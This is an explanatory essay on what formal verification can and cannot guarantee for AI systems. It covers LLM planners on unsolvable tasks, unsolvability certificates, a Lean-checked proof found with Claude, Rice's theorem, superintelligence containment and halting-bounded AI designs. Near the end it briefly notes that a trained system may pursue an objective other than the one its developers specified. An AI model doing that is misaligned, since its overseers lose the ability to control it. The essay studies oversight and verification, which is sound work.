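| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro came out in 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. The classical planners had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per task, though they often solve a task in seconds on one processor core. The language models need large clusters of specialised chips, so the comparison covers what the systems can solve, not how much computing power they use.

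A language model alone isn't an accurate planner, since it may output a plan that doesn't work. A system that outputs the model's plan if VAL accepts it and "don't know" otherwise is accurate, provided VAL has no errors. Accurate planners can also be combined without adding errors. Scorpion Maidu did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in four of the eight domains and worse in the other four. A system that used the stronger planner in each domain would have solved 279 tasks.

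VAL can't help when there is no plan to check, so a checker would need something else, such as a certificate of unsolvability. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their results don't show how well the same models can recognize that a task has no plan.

### Tasks that have no plan

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) tested four models on 50 planning tasks written in ordinary language, ten of them unsolvable. Each model tried every task with nine methods, for a total of 1,800 attempts. With six of the methods, the model had to output a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. With the other three, it acted step by step in a simulated environment, and a single forbidden action ended the attempt.

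The models declared a task unsolvable in 32 of the 360 episodes where no plan existed, and in only one of the 1,440 episodes where a plan did exist. They rarely gave this answer, but it was right 32 times out of 33. In most of the remaining episodes on unsolvable tasks, they went ahead with plans that couldn't work.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use "abstention" to mean declaring a task unsolvable. Under the definitions in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, that declaration is a definite answer. The models had no option to answer "don't know", so a low rate of such declarations is not evidence that they would not abstain if given that option.

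The tasks were unsolvable for obvious reasons. In one, a robot had to move balls with two grippers, but at the start neither gripper was free or holding a ball, so the robot could never pick anything up. In others, the destination city had no truck, or the goal was a tower in which each block had to be above the next and the last above the first. Models that had to output a complete plan correctly declared a task unsolvable 22 times, 13 of them on the robot task.

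The models were old when the study appeared. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were versions from July and August 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite came out in early 2025. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without training in extended reasoning because the prompting methods they were testing were designed for such models. Even the best combination, GPT-4o with a prompt to think step by step, solved only 31 of the 40 solvable tasks. Results for models of the GPT-4o generation are a poor guide to current ones, since GPT-4.1 solved 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. But training in reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will recognize unsolvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, identified only 27% of unsolvable block-stacking tasks.

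The benchmark tasks have finitely many states, so the breadth-first search that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used to find the shortest plans can also establish that a task has no solution. The failures on these tasks therefore don't confirm the impossibility theorem, even though it also concerns planning problems with no solution. Panigrahy and Sharan's result on finite graphs doesn't apply either, because it concerns graphs built from the system's own code, and the benchmark tasks are about balls, trucks and hospital beds.

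## What remains possible for verified AI

Users don't have to trust a planner when it outputs a plan, because a program such as VAL can check the plan. But if the planner reports that no plan exists, there is no plan to check. *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) says that users long had "no choice but to trust the planner blindly" in such cases.

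A planner can avoid this by producing a certificate, which is evidence that a simple, separate program can check. Users then have to trust only the checker. If a system reports "no plan" only after the checker has accepted a certificate, and otherwise outputs "don't know", its "no plan" answers are right as long as the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a certificate for a problem that has a plan. This is true even if the planner has many bugs or is a neural network that nobody understands.

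### Invariants as certificates

An invariant of the kind described earlier can serve as a certificate. Suppose a planning problem starts at the number 1, the only move adds 2, and the goal is 4. The set of odd numbers is a certificate that no plan exists, and a checker has to confirm three things about it:

- The start is in the set, because 1 is odd.
- No move leads out of the set, because an odd number plus 2 is odd.
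- The goal is not in the set, because 4 is even.

Every reachable state is therefore odd, so the checker can rule out 4 without visiting the infinitely many reachable states.

All three conditions are necessary. The set containing only 1, 3 and 5 includes the start and excludes the goal, but a move leads from 5 to 7, which is outside the set. The set of all whole numbers includes the start, and no move leaves it, but it also includes the goal.

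A problem can have many certificates. The set of 1, 3 and every number above 4 would also work here. It includes numbers that no sequence of moves can reach, such as 6, but this doesn't make it invalid, as with the invariants for the five-state machines.

### Certificates for finite planning tasks

*Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) develops certificates of this kind for propositional planning and proves that a certificate exists exactly when a task has no plan.

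The set of states in a certificate may be far too large to list, so the planner writes a logical formula that is true in exactly the states in the set. Suppose the robot from the previous section, whose two grippers are neither free nor holding a ball, has to move ball 1 to another room. A suitable formula is "neither gripper is free, neither is holding a ball, and ball 1 is in the first room". It is true at the start and false at the goal. No action can make it false, because picking up a ball requires a free gripper, putting one down requires a gripper that holds it, and driving the robot doesn't move the ball.

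To check the second condition, the checker looks, for each action, for a state where the formula is true and the action is possible but would make the formula false. With arbitrary formulas, this can be extremely slow. Eriksson and colleagues therefore use restricted formats, such as decision diagrams (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the state), so that checking time grows only polynomially with the size of the task and the certificate.

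Planners seldom visit every reachable state. They discard states from which a quick estimate, called a heuristic, shows that the goal is out of reach. The certificate must justify each discard, so it combines the visited states with a separate invariant for the discarded ones.

Eriksson and colleagues added certificates to Fast Downward, an existing planner, and tested it on 702 unsolvable tasks. They used two heuristics. One ignores that actions can make conditions false, and the other, merge-and-shrink, works on a simplified version of the task with fewer states.

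| Heuristic | Tasks solved without certificates | Tasks solved with certificates | Certificates verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring deleted facts | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

The planner had 30 minutes per task and the checker had four hours, so the certificates required substantial extra computing time, though this was a first attempt with unoptimised programs. The alternative at the time was much cruder. A 2016 competition for proving tasks unsolvable had no way to check such answers, so it disqualified a planner from a whole domain if the planner wrongly reported that a task was unsolvable.

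Later work extends the method. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025), the invariant also tracks cost, and the checker confirms that every goal state in the set costs at least a given amount to reach. A plan that costs exactly that amount is therefore optimal. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) covers planning in which actions take time.

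Some finite tasks probably have no certificate of manageable size. If every unsolvable propositional task had a short certificate that could be checked quickly, NP (the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such certificates) would equal PSPACE, which hardly any complexity theorist expects.

### Problems for which no certificate exists

Unlimited state spaces add an obstacle besides size: for any sound checker that always finishes, some problem without a plan has no certificate that the checker accepts. To find such a problem, we build a planner that tries every possible text as a certificate, shortest first, and reports "no plan" if the checker accepts one. The planner is accurate because the checker is sound.

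Like every accurate planner, this one never reports "no plan" for the problem built from its own diagonal program, so the checker accepts no text as a certificate for that problem. The argument applies to invariants, proofs in set theory and any future certificate format.

Adding a rule for the missed problem produces a new checker that misses a different problem. But missing such artificial problems matters little to a developer who wants a certified planner for delivery routes.

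### A proof that nobody has read in full

A checker can also be useful when a certificate is too long for people to read. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is true if and only if a particular program that searches for a counterexample never stops. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore also be a certificate that this program runs forever.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model, and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from logical axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the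 proof were correct.

Even Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge describing the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". A proof can be correct even if untidy code and unnecessary steps make it hard to read.

Claude sometimes makes mistakes, but nobody had to trust it. Mathematicians did have to check that the proof was about the right statement, because a kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a particular line of code, but not that the line expresses the Riemann hypothesis. They had settled this before there was any proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the formal statement, short enough for a specialist to read, that they and others had already added to Mathlib.

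The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it has no hidden assumption. Two independently written checkers accepted all of it, one in about 28 minutes and the other in just over three minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Finding the proof took about six weeks.

The kernel itself could have had a bug, but checkers written separately in different programming languages are unlikely to share one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Guarantees like these still rest on assumptions, since a consistent logic as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. But it is much easier to trust a few axioms and a small program that many people have examined than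 to trust a large language model.

### Other properties of programs

The impossibility results extend beyond halting. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, as long as the property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others don't. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it correctly identifies prime numbers.

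Panigrahy and Sharan adapt this result to accurate, trusted systems. They call a program harmful if it ever enters one of a set of states specified in advance, and harmless otherwise. Suppose that the harmful states are those in which a program deletes the user's files, and that A classifies programs as "harmless" or "harmful" or outputs "don't know". Their construction then becomes:

```
Rice_program:
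    run A on Rice_program
    if A outputs "harmless":
        delete the user's files
    otherwise:
        stop
```

The program deletes the files if A outputs "harmless" and stops without deleting anything if A outputs "harmful". An accurate A must therefore abstain, and the program is harmless. People who trust A can prove this, as they could with the halting problem.

The theorem assumes that A always finishes and that running A does not itself lead to a harmful state. If A deleted files whenever it ran, Rice_program would too, and A could correctly output "harmful". For this property, A doesn't need to finish. If A ran forever, Rice_program would wait forever and delete nothing, so it would be a harmless program that A had failed to classify. The requirement that A finish matters for properties that require something to happen, such as printing a result.

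For the general version, Panigrahy and Sharan replace the two branches with one program that lacks the property and one that has it. They require that running A never automatically gives a program the property, but their proof also requires that running A never automatically takes it away. For example, if the property is never writing to disk and A keeps a log on disk, any program that runs A lacks the property, and A can correctly report that. Having the program simulate A in memory, including its log, instead of running A directly can repair the construction.

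### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that superintelligence cannot be contained, because no procedure can determine for every program whether running it would harm people. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, whereas developers study particular ones. Similarly, the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement does not prevent mathematicians from proving particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

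Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, so verifying the machine would mean verifying all of them. CSER answers that developers could build a machine that doesn't do this, and that a system that ran programs indiscriminately would hardly count as superintelligent.

CSER's reply rebuts the claim that containment is mathematically impossible. It is less convincing in suggesting that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". Antihydra turned up in a list of all six-state machines, without anyone designing it to be difficult. Whether it stops is still unknown, though nobody has shown that the question is unanswerable. CSER also grants that the consequences of complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice.

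The same reply applies to all results of this kind. A developer only needs to write one program together with a proof that it is safe, not to have a method that can verify every program. If the developer can't find a proof, they can choose a different design. Some safe programs have no proof that a given checker accepts, and the developer does not use those programs.

Verification requires the developer or the system to give up some options that would have been safe. For example, an AI system might have to attach a proof of safety to each action, and a checker would block any action without one. This is similar to what programmers call proof-carrying code. The checker can be small and fast, but it will also block safe actions when the proof is too long or the system can't find one.

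A proof also covers only what the developer has defined. If a map leaves out a bridge, a system could prove from the map that no route crosses the river, even though one does. Panigrahy and Sharan note that safety can be difficult to specify formally for complex tasks. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case because mathematicians already agreed on exactly what it meant.

### AI systems that always halt

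Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, want to apply this approach to entire AI systems. They assume we have a program that checks whether a system's output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs would pass this check. They therefore propose building systems from components and operations already known to preserve the desired property, and ensuring that every system halts.

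A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, one could run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and judge each output. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this would take far too long. An input of 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text, has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible values. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ inputs as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer checking a trillion inputs a second would need about 38,000 years to get through them.

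Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is a filter. The judge examines each output as the system produces it and replaces any unacceptable output with a default known to be acceptable. This guarantees that every output passes the judge, without the need to test every input. It is a good design, similar to using VAL to check a language model's plans. But the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they say that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

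AI agents raise a further problem because they run a model repeatedly in a loop, which may never halt even if each run does. One remedy in the paper is a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a fixed number of steps. Another is a utility function that subtracts an ever-growing penalty for time, so that stopping eventually has higher utility than continuing. The counter works whatever the system is trying to do, but the utility function works only if the system maximises it. A trained system may instead pursue a different objective from the one its developers specified, a concern described at the start of the paper.

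Melo and colleagues overstate the benefit of guaranteed halting when they write that it also makes other properties decidable. For any program P, we can build a system that receives a number n, runs P for n steps, and outputs "bad" if P has stopped by then and "good" otherwise. This system halts on every input, and it never outputs "bad" if and only if P runs forever. A procedure that could decide whether any such system ever outputs "bad" would therefore solve the halting problem.

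A fixed limit on the number of steps or the length of the input makes the question decidable because it leaves only finitely many cases to check. The neural network with L-bit inputs has such a limit, and so does an agent with a step counter. Melo and colleagues also make clear that being able to decide whether a system is aligned does not make it aligned.

### The objection from Trakhtenbrot's theorem

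In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that restricting AI to finite, halting systems doesn't solve the problem. The objection uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A structure is a collection of objects and the relations between them, such as the parts of a computer and their connections.

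To prove the theorem, one writes, for any Turing machine, a sentence describing a complete run that ends with the machine stopping, including the symbol on each tape square at each moment. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if the machine halts. So the machine never halts if and only if the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure. A program that could list every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore confirm every case of non-halting, which no program can do.

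Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine, for every safety property, whether it holds across all possible finite hardware configurations. This is correct, but it doesn't refute what Melo and colleagues say about systems with a fixed limit. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any single finite system, but notes, as Melo and colleagues had, that the search may take impossibly long.

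Gumbau Mezquita answers that an AI system which modifies itself needs the broader guarantee, because nobody knows which configuration it will produce next. This is a good reason not to rely on exhaustive searches, since each new version would need another one, but it doesn't rule out proofs. Trakhtenbrot's theorem excludes a method that works for every sentence, but a particular sentence may have a short proof that covers all finite structures.

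The paper's theorems do not imply its further claim that a self-modifying system can have a lasting certificate of safety only if its behaviour eventually stops changing. Suppose a program is "safe" if it outputs an even number for every input. Each new version adds 2 to every output of the previous version, unless the previous version outputs 0 for input 0, in which case the new version adds 1 to every output. This rule meets the paper's conditions because it can turn a safe program (one that always outputs 0) into an unsafe one (one that always outputs 1).

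If the first version always outputs 2, the later ones always output 4, 6, 8 and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that every version is safe. More generally, anyone who knows that the current version is safe can run it on the input 0 to find out whether the next version will be safe. The paper's theorem does rule out a method that works for every modification rule of this kind and for every program, including programs not already known to be safe.

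Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a checker that finishes in finite time can examine only part of a system's behaviour, so it can miss a failure. This is true of testing, since a program that passes tests on a million inputs may still fail on the next one. But a checker that examines a proof about the program's code does not have this limit, just as the checker for the odd numbers did not have to check each one.

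For a similar reason, the paper maintains, the supervisor of a very capable AI system doesn't have to be equally capable. Lean's kernel couldn't find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it could check one.
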